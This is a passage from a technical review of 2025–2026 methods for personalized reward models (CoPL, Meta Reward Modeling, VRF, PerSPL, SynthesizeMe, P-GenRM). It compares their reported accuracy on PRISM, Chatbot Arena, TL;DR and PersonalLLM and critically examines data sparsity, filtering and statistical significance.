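| Four groups, 16 each | 56.2% | 56.0% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Four groups, uneven | 56.2% | 56.8% | 57.4% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| TL;DR, 8 each | 49.6% | 49.5% | 50.1% | 96.6% | 73.1% |
| TL;DR, uneven | 49.6% | 49.4% | 50.2% | 96.2% | 73.1% |
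| PersonalLLM, 16 each | 62.9% | 70.8% | 66.3% | 74.9% | None |
| PersonalLLM, uneven | 62.9% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 74.4% | None |

When the number of comparisons varied between users, CoPL's score fell by at most half a point, while VPL's fell by almost three points on PersonalLLM. These scores are averages over all users, so predictions may still be poor for people with only one or two comparisons.

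CoPL did about as well on 100 unseen users, who each supplied 8 or 16 comparisons, even in the uneven versions. But with two groups, its lead over the pooled model for these users was only 1.1 points, measured on 5,000 test choices, and could be due to chance.

The overall figures for two groups understate the differences between the methods, because the groups agreed on almost half of the test pairs. For seen users, Choi and colleagues also report results separately for the pairs on which the groups agreed and those on which they disagreed.

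| Pairs | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | CoPL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups agree | 74.5% | 72.7% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| The groups disagree | 49.9% | 50.3% | 49.8% | 56.9% | 57.7% |

VPL and PAL did no better than chance on pairs where the groups disagreed, so they had learned only the preferences that the groups shared. CoPL gained seven points over the pooled model on these pairs but lost three where the groups agreed. The oracle reached only 57.7% on the pairs where they disagreed, although it had the true groups and far more data. The language model was evidently poor at identifying from the text which answer was more helpful or more honest.

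CoPL's graph did much better on responses it contained, predicting 85% of held-out choices with two groups and 90% with four. Most of the reward model's errors therefore come from judging new text, and better user vectors could fix few of them. CoPL scored about the same with larger versions of Gemma, which had 7 billion and 27 billion parameters.

The TL;DR result warrants more caution because length is easy to learn, so an oracle trained on nearly 20,000 consistent choices should do better than 73%. PAL's best version reached 93% on similar data with a much smaller language model. Choi and colleagues attribute CoPL's lead over the oracle to learning several tasks together, but poor training of the oracle seems at least as likely an explanation.

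PAL's score of 50% is also weak evidence about PAL in general. The test used PAL-A, the version that is harder to train, with ten prototypes and eight comparisons per user, compared with about 2,100 per user in PAL's own experiment. Two equal groups with opposite tastes also make it hard for any method that learns users and text together to start learning. Their choices cancel out until the model can distinguish the groups, so it gets no signal that length matters. CoPL separates the groups in the graph before training the language model.

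### Few comparisons per user, several judges per pair

These data are sparse for each user but not for each item. In the two-group test, 10,000 users made 80,000 comparisons on a survey of 25,993 pairs, so each pair had about three judges on average. Each response had at least as many judges as the pair it belonged to.

| Data | Comparisons per user | Pairs in the survey | Average judges per pair |
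|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback-P, two groups | 8 | 25,993 | 3.1 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four groups | 16 | 25,993 | 6.2 |
| TL;DR, two groups | 8 | 19,824 | 4.0 |
| PersonalLLM | 16 | 14,435 | 11.1 |
| PRISM | Median of 19 rated turns | No common survey | 1 |

Three judges per pair are enough to connect nearly all users indirectly. With two groups, each user shares a pair with only about 25 of the 10,000 users, or 0.25% (eight pairs with about three other judges each). Those 25 share pairs with around 500 more, a third step reaches about two-thirds of all users, and a fourth reaches nearly all of them.

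The number of judges per pair also limits how accurate the graph's predictions can be. Suppose a program knew every user's group but could only repeat what another member of that group had chosen. Each pair has an average of 1.5 judges from each group. If the judges are spread at random, 21% of pairs have none from the user's own group. The program would have to guess on those pairs, so its accuracy would be 89%, not far above the graph's 85%. With half as many users, 46% of pairs would have no judge from the user's group, and the program's accuracy would fall to 77%.

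Choi and colleagues varied the number of users from 5,000 to 20,000 while keeping the survey the same size. CoPL's accuracy was stable except with 5,000 users, where it dropped, and doubling each user's comparisons restored it. They conclude that the method needs enough comparisons in total. But because the survey stayed the same size, the total number of comparisons and the number of judges per pair rose together, so either could explain the result. With 10,000 users making eight random comparisons each, the graph would split into many small pieces once the survey exceeded about 560,000 pairs.

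Members of a small group share their taste with fewer users. If one group makes up 10% of users in the two-group test, a member has judged the same pairs as only two or three people from their own group. They also choose the same response as about ten people from the majority, because the groups agree on so many pairs. CoPL's accuracy fell for minorities on UltraFeedback-P. In the four-group version, it correctly predicted 57% of the truthfulness group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but 53% when that group was the smallest, with a tenth of the users. On TL;DR, where the groups disagree about every pair, accuracy stayed stable even when one group outnumbered the other nine to one.

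### One rater per response

CoPL's graph would be almost useless on PRISM because, as in the classical method, each participant would form a separate piece of it, and no messages would pass between participants. A new participant would have no neighbours with vectors for CoPL to average. CoPL could still train a vector for each seen participant through the language model, but this is close to the version without the graph, which barely beat the pooled model.

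Choi and colleagues acknowledge that CoPL depends on overlap between annotators. They argue that existing datasets often have this overlap, and cite HelpSteer2 and the data behind *Diverging Preferences*, among others. CoPL can use such datasets only if they also identify each annotator across pairs.

For data in which users have not rated the same responses, CoPL suggests using sentence embeddings to link responses with similar texts. Two PRISM participants who asked whether God exists could then be neighbours, although they read different answers. But sentence embeddings tend to place texts on the same subject close together, whereas annotators disagree most often about length. A link between a short and a long answer about religion would extend a user's preference for the short answer to the long one. The links would have to join answers that the same people tend to like, but identifying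 those answers is the problem the graph was supposed to solve.

The shared prompts in Community Alignment would suit CoPL better. Each person judged about as few prompts as in the two-group test, but each prompt has more judges, at least ten. Choi and colleagues didn't test CoPL on these prompts, though, and real annotators contradict themselves and don't divide into two or four groups. Ten of them per prompt may therefore give the graph less information than three simulated judges did.

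## Three repairs of 2026 for users with few comparisons

CoPL can only place a user who has judged some of the same answers as other people, and most chatbot users never do. Three methods from 2026 work without this overlap. Like PReF and LoRe, they represent each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared functions computed from text, and they try to find better weights for users with few comparisons. They could do this by getting more information about a person's taste or by starting from a better prior, which is a guess about people in general. A better prior can make predictions more accurate, but it can't make a reward personal because it is the same for everyone.

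### Shrinking an uncertain weight towards the average

Suppose the weights that people put on thoroughness average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new user makes four comparisons, and a weight of 0.2 fits them best. As the LoRe example showed, four comparisons can easily leave a standard error of 0.5, so the user's own estimate is much less reliable than the average. If both follow roughly normal distributions, the best compromise weights each by the inverse of its variance:

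$$\hat w=\frac{0.6/0.2^2+0.2/0.5^2}{1/0.2^2+1/0.5^2}=\frac{15+0.8}{25+4}\approx 0.54.$$

The table shows how the compromise changes if further comparisons keep pointing to 0.2.

| Comparisons | Standard error of the user's own estimate | Share of the compromise that comes from the user | Compromise | Typical remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 14% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
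| 40 | 0.16 | 62% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.05 |

With four comparisons, the raw estimate has a typical error of 0.5, and shrinkage prevents most of the harm from using it. But the result is hardly better than ignoring the user's choices and using the average, which has a typical error of 0.20. If real tastes vary about this much, a good method with four comparisons per person should score slightly above a pooled model.

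### Meta Reward Modeling: a learned starting point

LoRe can put all of a user's weight on one function after a single comparison. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), the method of *One Adapts to Any*, limits how far the weights can move. Every user starts from the same weights $w_0$ and takes one gradient step, or a few:

$$w_i = w_0-\alpha\,\nabla L_i(w_0),$$

where $L_i$ is the usual penalty on the user's comparisons and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Plain factorisation has no special starting point and fits the weights until the penalty stops falling.

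MRM learns $w_0$ and the basis together, treating each user as a separate small learning problem:

1. Pick two users and split each one's comparisons, with 10% for adaptation and 90% for checking.
2. Starting from $w_0$, take one step on the adaptation part.
3. Measure the loss of the new weights on the checking part.
4. Adjust $w_0$ and the basis functions to reduce that loss, then return to the first step with other users.

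The basis improves only if a single step on a few comparisons helps predict the rest. On PRISM, half of a person's conversations contain about ten rated turns, so the adaptation part would hold about one comparison.

The scale of the basis determines how much one gradient step changes the predictions. Suppose both starting weights are 0.5, the user chooses an answer that scores one point higher on the first function and one point lower on the second, and $\alpha$ is 0.001, the value for PRISM. An ordinary gradient step changes the weights to 0.5005 and 0.4995, and the predicted probability of that choice rises from 50% to 50.02%. If the basis gave scores 30 times larger, the same step would raise it to 71%. Training can thus adjust how strongly users depart from the average, in effect learning a prior from the seen users.

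MRM also gives more weight to users it serves badly. In step 4 it multiplies each user's loss by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that half the users in the batch exceed and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If two users have losses of 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold lies midway, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. The published formula adds up the loss over a user's comparisons, so a user with more comparisons could also count as harder to serve.

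On PRISM, MRM predicted 64.8% of choices for seen users and 64.9% for unseen ones, compared with 64.3% and 64.2% for a pooled model on the same embeddings. *One Adapts to Any* reports larger gains only where MRM used embeddings from a newer reward model than its competitors did. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 comparisons per seen user and 50 per unseen user, MRM scored 68.7% and 69.0% on the older embeddings, about one point above the pooled model. Raising the number of comparisons per seen user to 150 barely changed these results.

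When users' weights were fitted without the meta-learned start, accuracy on unseen PRISM users fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model. The learned start therefore mostly removes the harm from personal weights. Giving MRM a second basis function improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. With one function, users can rank answers differently only if their weights differ in sign, so personal rankings seem to contribute little.

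Accuracy is below 50% for a fifth of the worst-served PRISM users, but the tests have few comparisons per person, so some people will score badly by luck. The last column of the table shows what would happen if MRM had the same 65% chance of predicting any choice by any user, and each user had ten test comparisons.

| Users | MRM, seen | MRM, unseen | Unseen, without extra weight for badly served users | Luck alone |
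|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.8% | 64.9% | 64.5% | 65% |
| Worst half | 52.8% | 53.2% | 52.7% | 53% |
| Worst fifth | 43.4% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 44% |
| Worst tenth | 37.9% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 37% |

The match is close enough that these figures give no evidence that MRM serves any group of users worse than others. Such a group may exist, but finding it would take more test comparisons per person. Training has the same problem, because a user can have a high loss on a handful of comparisons by chance and be mistaken for one who is hard to serve. The extra weight raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst tenth of unseen users and by 0.4 points for all unseen users.

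### Variational Reward Factorization: a distribution for each user

A single set of weights doesn't show whether it rests on two comparisons or two hundred. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method of Lee and colleagues, therefore describes each user by a normal distribution over a space of 64 coordinates. A language model embeds the two answers in each comparison, and a small network turns the embeddings into a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each coordinate. VRF then combines the user's comparisons, giving more weight to those with a small spread:

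$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Each basis function also has a normal distribution in this space, which training learns. VRF measures the distance from the user to each one,

$$d_{uk}=\frac{1}{64}\Big(\lVert\mu_u-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_u-\sigma_k\rVert^2\Big),$$

and makes the weight on function $k$ proportional to $\exp(-d_{uk}/T)$, where $T$ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest function. The weights are positive and sum to one. A new user needs one pass through the network and no fitting, as in VPL.

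The combination formula resembles the one in the shrinkage example but has no term for the population average, so with one comparison, the user's distribution is the distribution for that comparison. Any pull towards the population has to come from training, which penalises user distributions that lie far from the basis distributions. Lee and colleagues also hoped the spread would be larger for people with mixed tastes, but four comparisons with a spread of 1 each give a combined spread of 0.5, whether they agree or contradict one another. The network processes each comparison separately, so its outputs can't reflect the contradiction either.

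The spread doesn't necessarily make the weights more cautious. If all the basis distributions have the same spread, the second part of the distance is the same for each and cancels out, so two users with the same mean get identical weights even if one is more uncertain. If the spreads differ, an uncertain user's weights shift towards functions with a similar spread, which may not be the ones the population favours.

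VRF is more directly cautious in the predicted probabilities. Let $m$ be the user's weighted average of the reward differences that the basis functions assign to a pair, and let $v$ be their weighted variance. VRF replaces the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(m)$ with

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

Suppose a user has equal weights on two basis functions, which assign differences of 4 and −2. Then $m$ is 1 and $v$ is 9, and the probability falls from 73% to 62%. Dividing by a positive number never changes which answer VRF predicts the user will choose, so the correction can improve accuracy only through its effect on training. The correction depends on disagreement between the basis functions, not on the amount of data, so a user with a thousand comparisons and truly balanced tastes gets the same correction as one about whom little is known.

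On PRISM, where seen users supplied an average of 9.1 comparisons and unseen users 9.6, VRF scored 62.1% for seen users, against 60.0% for the pooled model, and 61.6% for unseen users, against 60.2%. On Reddit TL;DR, it scored 63.3% for seen users with 150 comparisons each, against 61.5%, and 62.4% for unseen users with 50 each, against 60.4%. Its probabilities on PRISM were also better calibrated, with the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On Reddit with 150 comparisons per seen user, the gap grew slightly.

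VRF's lead over PAL, the best competitor on unseen PRISM users, was largest when each user supplied only one comparison. One choice carries at most one bit, and VRF obtains no other information about the user, so most of that lead probably comes from better shared functions and a better prior. Lee and colleagues' ablations support this explanation. Accuracy on unseen users fell by 1.3 points when they replaced the learned prior with a standard normal distribution, by 1.0 when they weighted all comparisons equally, and by 3.5, to below the pooled model, when they used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

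### PerSPL: guessed labels for a shared pool of answers

Answers are cheap to produce, while people's judgements of them are not. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, short for personalized semi-supervised preference learning, add a large pool of prompts with one answer each. The pool is the same for all users and has no judgements in it. PerSPL guesses whether each user would like an answer, then trains on its own guesses:

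1. Train a LoRe-style reward model on the real comparisons.
2. For each user, fit a curve that converts a reward into the probability that it belongs to an answer the user chose instead of one they rejected. The curve can only rise or stay level.
3. Score the pool. Label an answer as liked if its probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.8, label it as disliked if the probability is below 0.2, and skip it otherwise.
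4. Restart the reward model from random values, train it on the real comparisons and the guessed labels, and return to the second step.

Ordinary training makes these guesses unreliable because comparisons fix only the difference between two rewards. A model could score a user's chosen and rejected answers at 12 and 11 on one prompt and at 2 and 1 on another. It predicts both choices correctly, but any threshold between 2 and 11 would label both answers to the first prompt as liked and both answers to the second as disliked. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty on the average reward of each pair,

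$$\left(\frac{r_i(x,y)+r_i(x,y')}{2}\right)^2,$$

which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. One threshold at 0 then separates all the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

Xu and colleagues tested the penalty and the guessed labels separately on Reddit TL;DR. Each unseen user supplied 50 comparisons.

| Training | 100 per seen user: seen / unseen | 150 per seen user: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|
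| Real comparisons only | 69.5% / 69.7% | 69.0% / 69.6% |
| With the penalty | 69.4% / 69.5% | 69.1% / 70.3% |
| With guessed labels but no penalty | 63.7% / 68.6% | 62.5% / 62.5% |
| With both (PerSPL) | 70.7% / 70.1% | 70.9% / 70.3% |

Guessed labels lower scores without the penalty. With it, they raise scores by 1.3 and 1.8 points for seen users, but by only 0.6 and 0.0 for unseen users. They explain little of PerSPL's lead over LoRe. With 100 comparisons per seen user, LoRe scored 65.3% on those users, and PerSPL's reward model beat it by 4.2 points even without guessed labels or the penalty. The two models have the same architecture, so that difference must come from their training.

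The model can learn from the pool what answers look like, which can help it learn more stable reward functions. But the pool contains no information about what any particular user likes, so if the model is wrong about a user's taste, the guessed labels repeat the mistake. The curve in the second step offers little protection against this, because PerSPL fits it to the same comparisons used to train the model. If the model reproduces all of a user's choices and the penalty has centred the pairs, the curve jumps almost directly from 0 to 1, and nearly every answer in the pool gets a confident label. This may be why changing the threshold hardly affected accuracy in a test on simulated users.

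The pool helps more when it resembles the answers people judged. In another simulation with deliberately noisy choices, a pool from the same language models raised accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 0.7 points for a pool from two other models.

### Reward models that get worse after adapting

Personal weights are useful only if the functions they combine differ enough. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied mixture-of-experts reward models, which combine the scores of several small reward models called experts. A router network reads the prompt and sets the weights. To adapt the model to a user, the researchers kept the experts fixed and updated only the router.

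On PersonalLLM's simulated users, adaptation lowered the accuracy of a conventional mixture by 0.74 points and that of MiCRo, an earlier mixture method, by 0.90, but raised the accuracy of a version trained with three extra penalties by 2.47. The penalties made the router choose fewer experts for each prompt and spread prompts over all the experts, and they reduced the correlation between the experts' reward differences. In a separate test on online forum posts, the average correlation was 0.59 for the conventional experts and 0.01 with the penalties. When experts are as alike as the conventional ones, fitting a user's few choices may amplify small, accidental differences between them.

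The benefit was much larger on a dataset in which each task was to favour one quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. With 50 comparisons, the conventional mixture improved by 9.6 points and the penalised version by 25.8, to 72.1%. A person's choices, though, mix several qualities rather than consistently favouring one. The penalties also lowered accuracy on general preference data by about one point before adaptation.

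VRF includes a similar penalty that keeps its basis distributions apart. Without it, accuracy on unseen PRISM users fell from 61.6% to 58.2%. Both penalties can increase the effect of the same comparisons on the reward, though neither adds information about the user.

### The methods of 2025, tested again

All three papers reran earlier methods. The next table shows their results beside those Bose and colleagues published for LoRe. Paired figures are accuracy for seen and unseen users, and single figures are averages of the two groups. The MRM scores shown are for the same embeddings its competitors used.

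| Test and source | Comparisons per seen / unseen user | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | PReF | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 3.8 / 3.9 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.9 | 71.0 | — | — |
| PRISM, *One Adapts to Any* | Half of about six conversations | 64.3 / 64.2 | 64.6 / 64.0 | 61.7 / 61.4 | 63.0 / 63.1 | — | MRM: 64.8 / 64.9 |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 9.1 / 9.6 | 60.0 / 60.2 | 59.6 / 58.8 | 60.8 / 60.8 | 60.4 / 59.7 | — | VRF: 62.1 / 61.6 |
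| TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | 150 / 50 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 66.5 | — | — |
| TL;DR, *One Adapts to Any* | 150 / 50 | 68.1 / 68.2 | 67.7 / 67.9 | 66.3 / 66.7 | 68.5 / 68.8 | — | MRM: 69.0 / 69.5 |
| TL;DR, Lee and colleagues | 150 / 50 | 61.5 / 60.4 | 58.7 / 56.7 | 61.7 / 60.6 | 62.3 / 61.0 | — | VRF: 63.3 / 62.4 |
| TL;DR, Xu and colleagues | 150 / 50 | 64.4 / 65.2 | 57.6 / 57.0 | 57.1 / 57.5 | 65.2 / 67.7 | — | PerSPL: 70.9 / 70.3 |
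| Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues | 25 / 12 | 80.3 / 78.1 | 64.9 / 61.9 | 58.4 / 58.4 | 81.3 / 78.4 | — | PerSPL: 83.0 / 81.0 |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse, Bose and colleagues | 45 / 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 85.7 | 93.8 | — | — |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse, Lee and colleagues | 45 / 9 | 90.3 / 90.5 | 86.4 / 86.9 | 88.8 / 89.3 | 89.4 / 88.6 | 94.4 / 81.1 | VRF: 95.6 / 95.1 |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse, Xu and colleagues | 45 / 9 | 81.7 / 81.8 | 82.8 / 82.6 | 81.0 / 80.5 | 92.7 / 91.2 | — | PerSPL: 93.1 / 92.6 |

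LoRe's 8.5-point lead over the pooled model on PRISM did not reappear in two reruns. LoRe scored more than a point below the pooled model in one and about level with it in the other. Differences in filtering are unlikely to explain this. *One Adapts to Any* used the same filter as Bose and colleagues. Lee and colleagues used a demographically balanced subset of 1,246 people and compared the highest-rated answer in each turn with the lowest-rated one, which gave each person more than twice as many comparisons as in the original test. Eldagla and colleagues found that a formatting error in LoRe's code revealed the chosen answers, an explanation that fits the reruns better.

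The underlying language model explains much of the variation in results between papers. *One Adapts to Any* used frozen embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that predicted 59.5% of PRISM choices without further training. Lee and colleagues trained all of a 0.6-billion-parameter general language model, which started at about 55%. Xu and colleagues tested most methods on embeddings from a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, but ran VPL on GPT-2 and PAL on OPT-350M, as in those methods' released code. The very low scores of VPL and PAL on Chatbot Arena are therefore weak evidence of how well they represent users.

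The size of the reported gains depends just as much on the strength of the pooled model. On PersonalLLM, LoRe led the pooled model by about ten points when both used frozen embeddings and data from 100 seen users. With 1,000 seen users and a fully trained language model, the pooled model overtook LoRe, even though PersonalLLM's simulated users suit LoRe's assumptions. On Reddit, the pooled model of Xu and colleagues did no better for seen users than the reward model they started from, which scored 64.5%, and its results varied by several points between runs. PerSPL's six-point lead over that pooled model on seen users therefore probably overstates its advantage.

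Like PRISM, the Chatbot Arena test uses real conversations and the small numbers of comparisons that these methods were designed for. On new users with 12 comparisons each, MRM scored 77.2%, below the pooled model's 78.1%. PerSPL did better than both, but the test covers only 38 unusually active people and 571 held-out choices, so its average lead of 2.2 points over LoRe amounts to about 13 choices. Xu and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points for that lead, based on five runs that used the same people and test choices and changed only which people were treated as new. The interval therefore doesn't include the uncertainty from testing so few people.

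## PersonalRewardBench: tests on real users with few comparisons

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench by selecting real people's choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, where users rarely judged the same answers. PAL and VPL did worse on it than a pooled model. Ryan and colleagues also used the benchmark to test a different approach, SynthesizeMe, in which a language model writes a description of each user.

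### How the filters affect the results

Ryan and colleagues first dropped users with fewer than five comparisons. They then used GPT-4o-mini to exclude requests whose answers reasonable people could not disagree about, such as sorting a list of numbers. Finally, they had five language models judge each remaining pair of answers in both orders and removed the pairs on which all five agreed.

| Data left | Chatbot Arena comparisons (users) | PRISM comparisons (users) |
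|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five comparisons | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Prompts open to personal taste | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which the models disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

Elsewhere, the paper reports 723 PRISM users, which matches the total across its training, validation and test groups. The median user has 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM.

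The filters make the gain from personalisation look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Only 13% of comparisons from active Chatbot Arena users passed the last two filters. On these, SynthesizeMe raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3, the 70-billion-parameter model used as a judge, by 5.3 points. If it made no difference to the other 87%, the gain across all of these users' comparisons would be 0.7 points.

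The last filter also lowers the scores of unpersonalised judges, because it removes the pairs that are easy for every model. Llama 3.3 was one of the five filtering models, so its score of 56.7% without personal information is partly a result of the filter. But the filter may also make personalisation look less useful, because models often disagree about answers of nearly equal quality, and people's choices between such answers may be close to random.

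### Which differences are larger than chance

Half of the users were test users, 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. Each method could adapt to the first 70% of a test user's data and had to predict the rest. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 284 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, about three per user. For PRISM, the confidence intervals imply a test set of about 3,100 comparisons.

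The table shows accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals, using Llama 3.1 8B. The plain judge is the language model itself, which is given the two answers and nothing about the user. The intervals in the lead columns are calculated from the published intervals as if the two methods' errors were independent.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | Pooled model's lead | PRISM | Pooled model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
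| Plain judge | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 14.6 ± 6.8 | 52.8 ± 1.2 | 11.5 ± 2.1 |
| PAL | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 11.6 ± 8.0 | 54.2 ± 1.7 | 10.1 ± 2.4 |
| VPL | 54.9 ± 5.7 | 13.4 ± 7.9 | 58.2 ± 1.8 | 6.1 ± 2.5 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 ± 4.0 | 6.7 ± 6.7 | 55.2 ± 1.3 | 9.1 ± 2.1 |
| Pooled model | 68.3 ± 5.5 | — | 64.3 ± 1.7 | — |
| Pooled model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7 ± 5.3 | −1.4 ± 7.6 | 62.7 ± 1.7 | 1.6 ± 2.4 |

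The pooled model beats the plain judge, PAL and VPL by statistically significant margins on both datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the differences among the other three are not significant. On PRISM, VPL is clearly ahead of both PAL and the plain judge, while PAL's 1.4-point lead over the plain judge could be chance. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PAL beat the plain judge on PRISM by 5.2 points but was almost five points behind the pooled model.

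The intervals may be too narrow, because their widths suggest that Ryan and colleagues treated comparisons by the same person as independent. The judges' scores also seem to count each pair twice, once in each order. SynthesizeMe's lead over the plain judge is therefore less certain than it looks in the table.

The pooled model also had far more training data. It doesn't need a history for each user, so Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, with 23,025 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. The filtered Chatbot Arena data have only 23 training users, who would have made about 235 comparisons in total at the average rate. PAL also had only two prototypes and a frozen language model.

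The pooled model was also the most accurate when every method was trained on the same people, so more data can't be the whole explanation. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* trained several methods on 1,232 PRISM participants and tested them on 139 others, who had an average of 14.5 comparisons each. The pooled model predicted 64.5% of choices correctly, compared with 62.7% for PReF, 62.5% for PAL, 60.3% for VPL and 56.5% for LoRe.

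Adding SynthesizeMe to the pooled model tests more directly whether personal information helps. It raised accuracy slightly in three of six cases (three model sizes on two datasets), and every change was within the margin of error.

### A written description in place of user weights

SynthesizeMe gives a judging model a short text about the user, called a persona, along with some of the user's earlier choices. It prepares them in three steps:

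1. A language model looks at pairs the user has already judged, guesses which answer the user chose, and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations that came with a wrong guess. It does this ten times with different random selections of pairs, then keeps the set of explanations that best predicts a few choices held back for validation.
2. The language model summarises those explanations as a persona.
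3. SynthesizeMe repeats the first step with the persona in view to select the most useful examples.

This approach doesn't require other users to have judged the same answers, and its explanations are meant to recover the reasons behind a user's choices. But a model can guess a choice correctly for the wrong reason, and there is almost no way to check for this when a user has little data. The median Chatbot Arena user has only one or two choices held back for validation. With two choices, at least one of ten sets of random guesses would get both right 94% of the time.

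The examples seem to matter more than the persona. With Llama 3.3, examples alone scored 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and 57.8% on PRISM. Adding the persona left the Chatbot Arena score unchanged and lowered the PRISM score to 57.0%. The persona alone scored 53.7% and 53.8%, no better than the plain judge. But personas helped the 8-billion-parameter model, especially when it used a persona-writing prompt that Ryan and colleagues had developed with the larger model.

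Many personas are also rather generic. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each PRISM participant's persona strongly matched that person's statement of what they wanted from a chatbot. Llama 3.3's personas matched 56% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% when paired with a random participant's statement.

On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison a user supplied, up to 15. The accuracy at each number of comparisons covers only users who supplied at least that many, so part of the rise may reflect differences between active and less active users. Accuracy on PRISM did not rise in the same way. Ryan and colleagues suggest that extra comparisons there come from longer conversations on the same few topics.

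### P-GenRM: borrowing from similar users

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains the judging model itself. For each new prompt, the model writes a persona suited to the situation and a set of weighted criteria, then scores the answers against them. It can therefore favor brief answers when a user is driving and more expressive ones when the same user is at leisure. Training starts with example evaluations from a stronger model, then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions and criteria that match the user's stated preferences.

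P-GenRM also brings back collaborative filtering. It converts the written preferences of known users into embeddings, groups them around 50 prototypes, and assigns a new user to the nearest one. It then scores each answer $m$ times from the user's own history and once from the preferences of each of $n$ similar users in that group:

$$s=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j^{\text{own}}+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k^{\text{similar}}.$$

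The two averages count equally, even if one contains more scores than the other. This approach finds similar users through descriptions of their tastes, so the users don't need to have judged any of the same answers.

| Scores from the user's own history | Scores from similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
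| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding scores from similar users helps little more than sampling further from the user's own history. Combining 16 scores from the user's own history with 8 from similar users beat 32 from the user's own history alone by less than half a point, well within the margin of error, though it took fewer runs. Increasing the number of similar users from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy.

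The last row is better evidence that P-GenRM learns something personal. Replacing the user's own history with the histories of eight similar people lowered the score by 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 on PRISM. Some of that drop may instead be because a similar user's preferences come from a different situation.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also reran the pooled model, which scored 67.2% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM. P-GenRM with a single score therefore leads it by 5.5 and 2.1 points. If the Chatbot Arena test set is the same, 5.5 points is about 16 comparisons. The published standard errors describe variation over five runs, so they don't include the uncertainty from testing so few people.

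### What information each method uses

| Method | From the user | From other people | From a language model's general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | Nothing specific to the user | Everybody's comparisons | A representation of the text |
| PAL, VPL and LoRe | Comparisons | Comparisons that train the shared functions | A representation of the text |
| CoPL | Comparisons of answers that others have judged | Choices between the same answers | A representation of new answers |
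| SynthesizeMe | Comparisons | Data for improving the persona-writing prompt | Likely reasons for a choice |
| P-GenRM | Comparisons, and stated preferences where available | Comparisons that train the judge, and similar users' preferences | Likely reasons for a choice |

SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM can use the general knowledge about people already in a language model. If a user chooses an answer that cites its sources, the model can infer that this user probably cares about evidence, whereas PAL has to learn any such pattern from its training users. But the model may fall back on stereotypes. Demographic details alone did not improve Llama 3.3's score on PRISM, which was 53.9% with them and 54.4% without.

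### Does higher accuracy lead to better answers?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied general reward models in a synthetic setting and found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger link for a new benchmark, whose name is confusingly similar to PersonalRewardBench. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with criteria for what that user wanted to know. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model and to train that model by reinforcement learning. Another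 language model then scored the quality of the resulting answers against the users' criteria.

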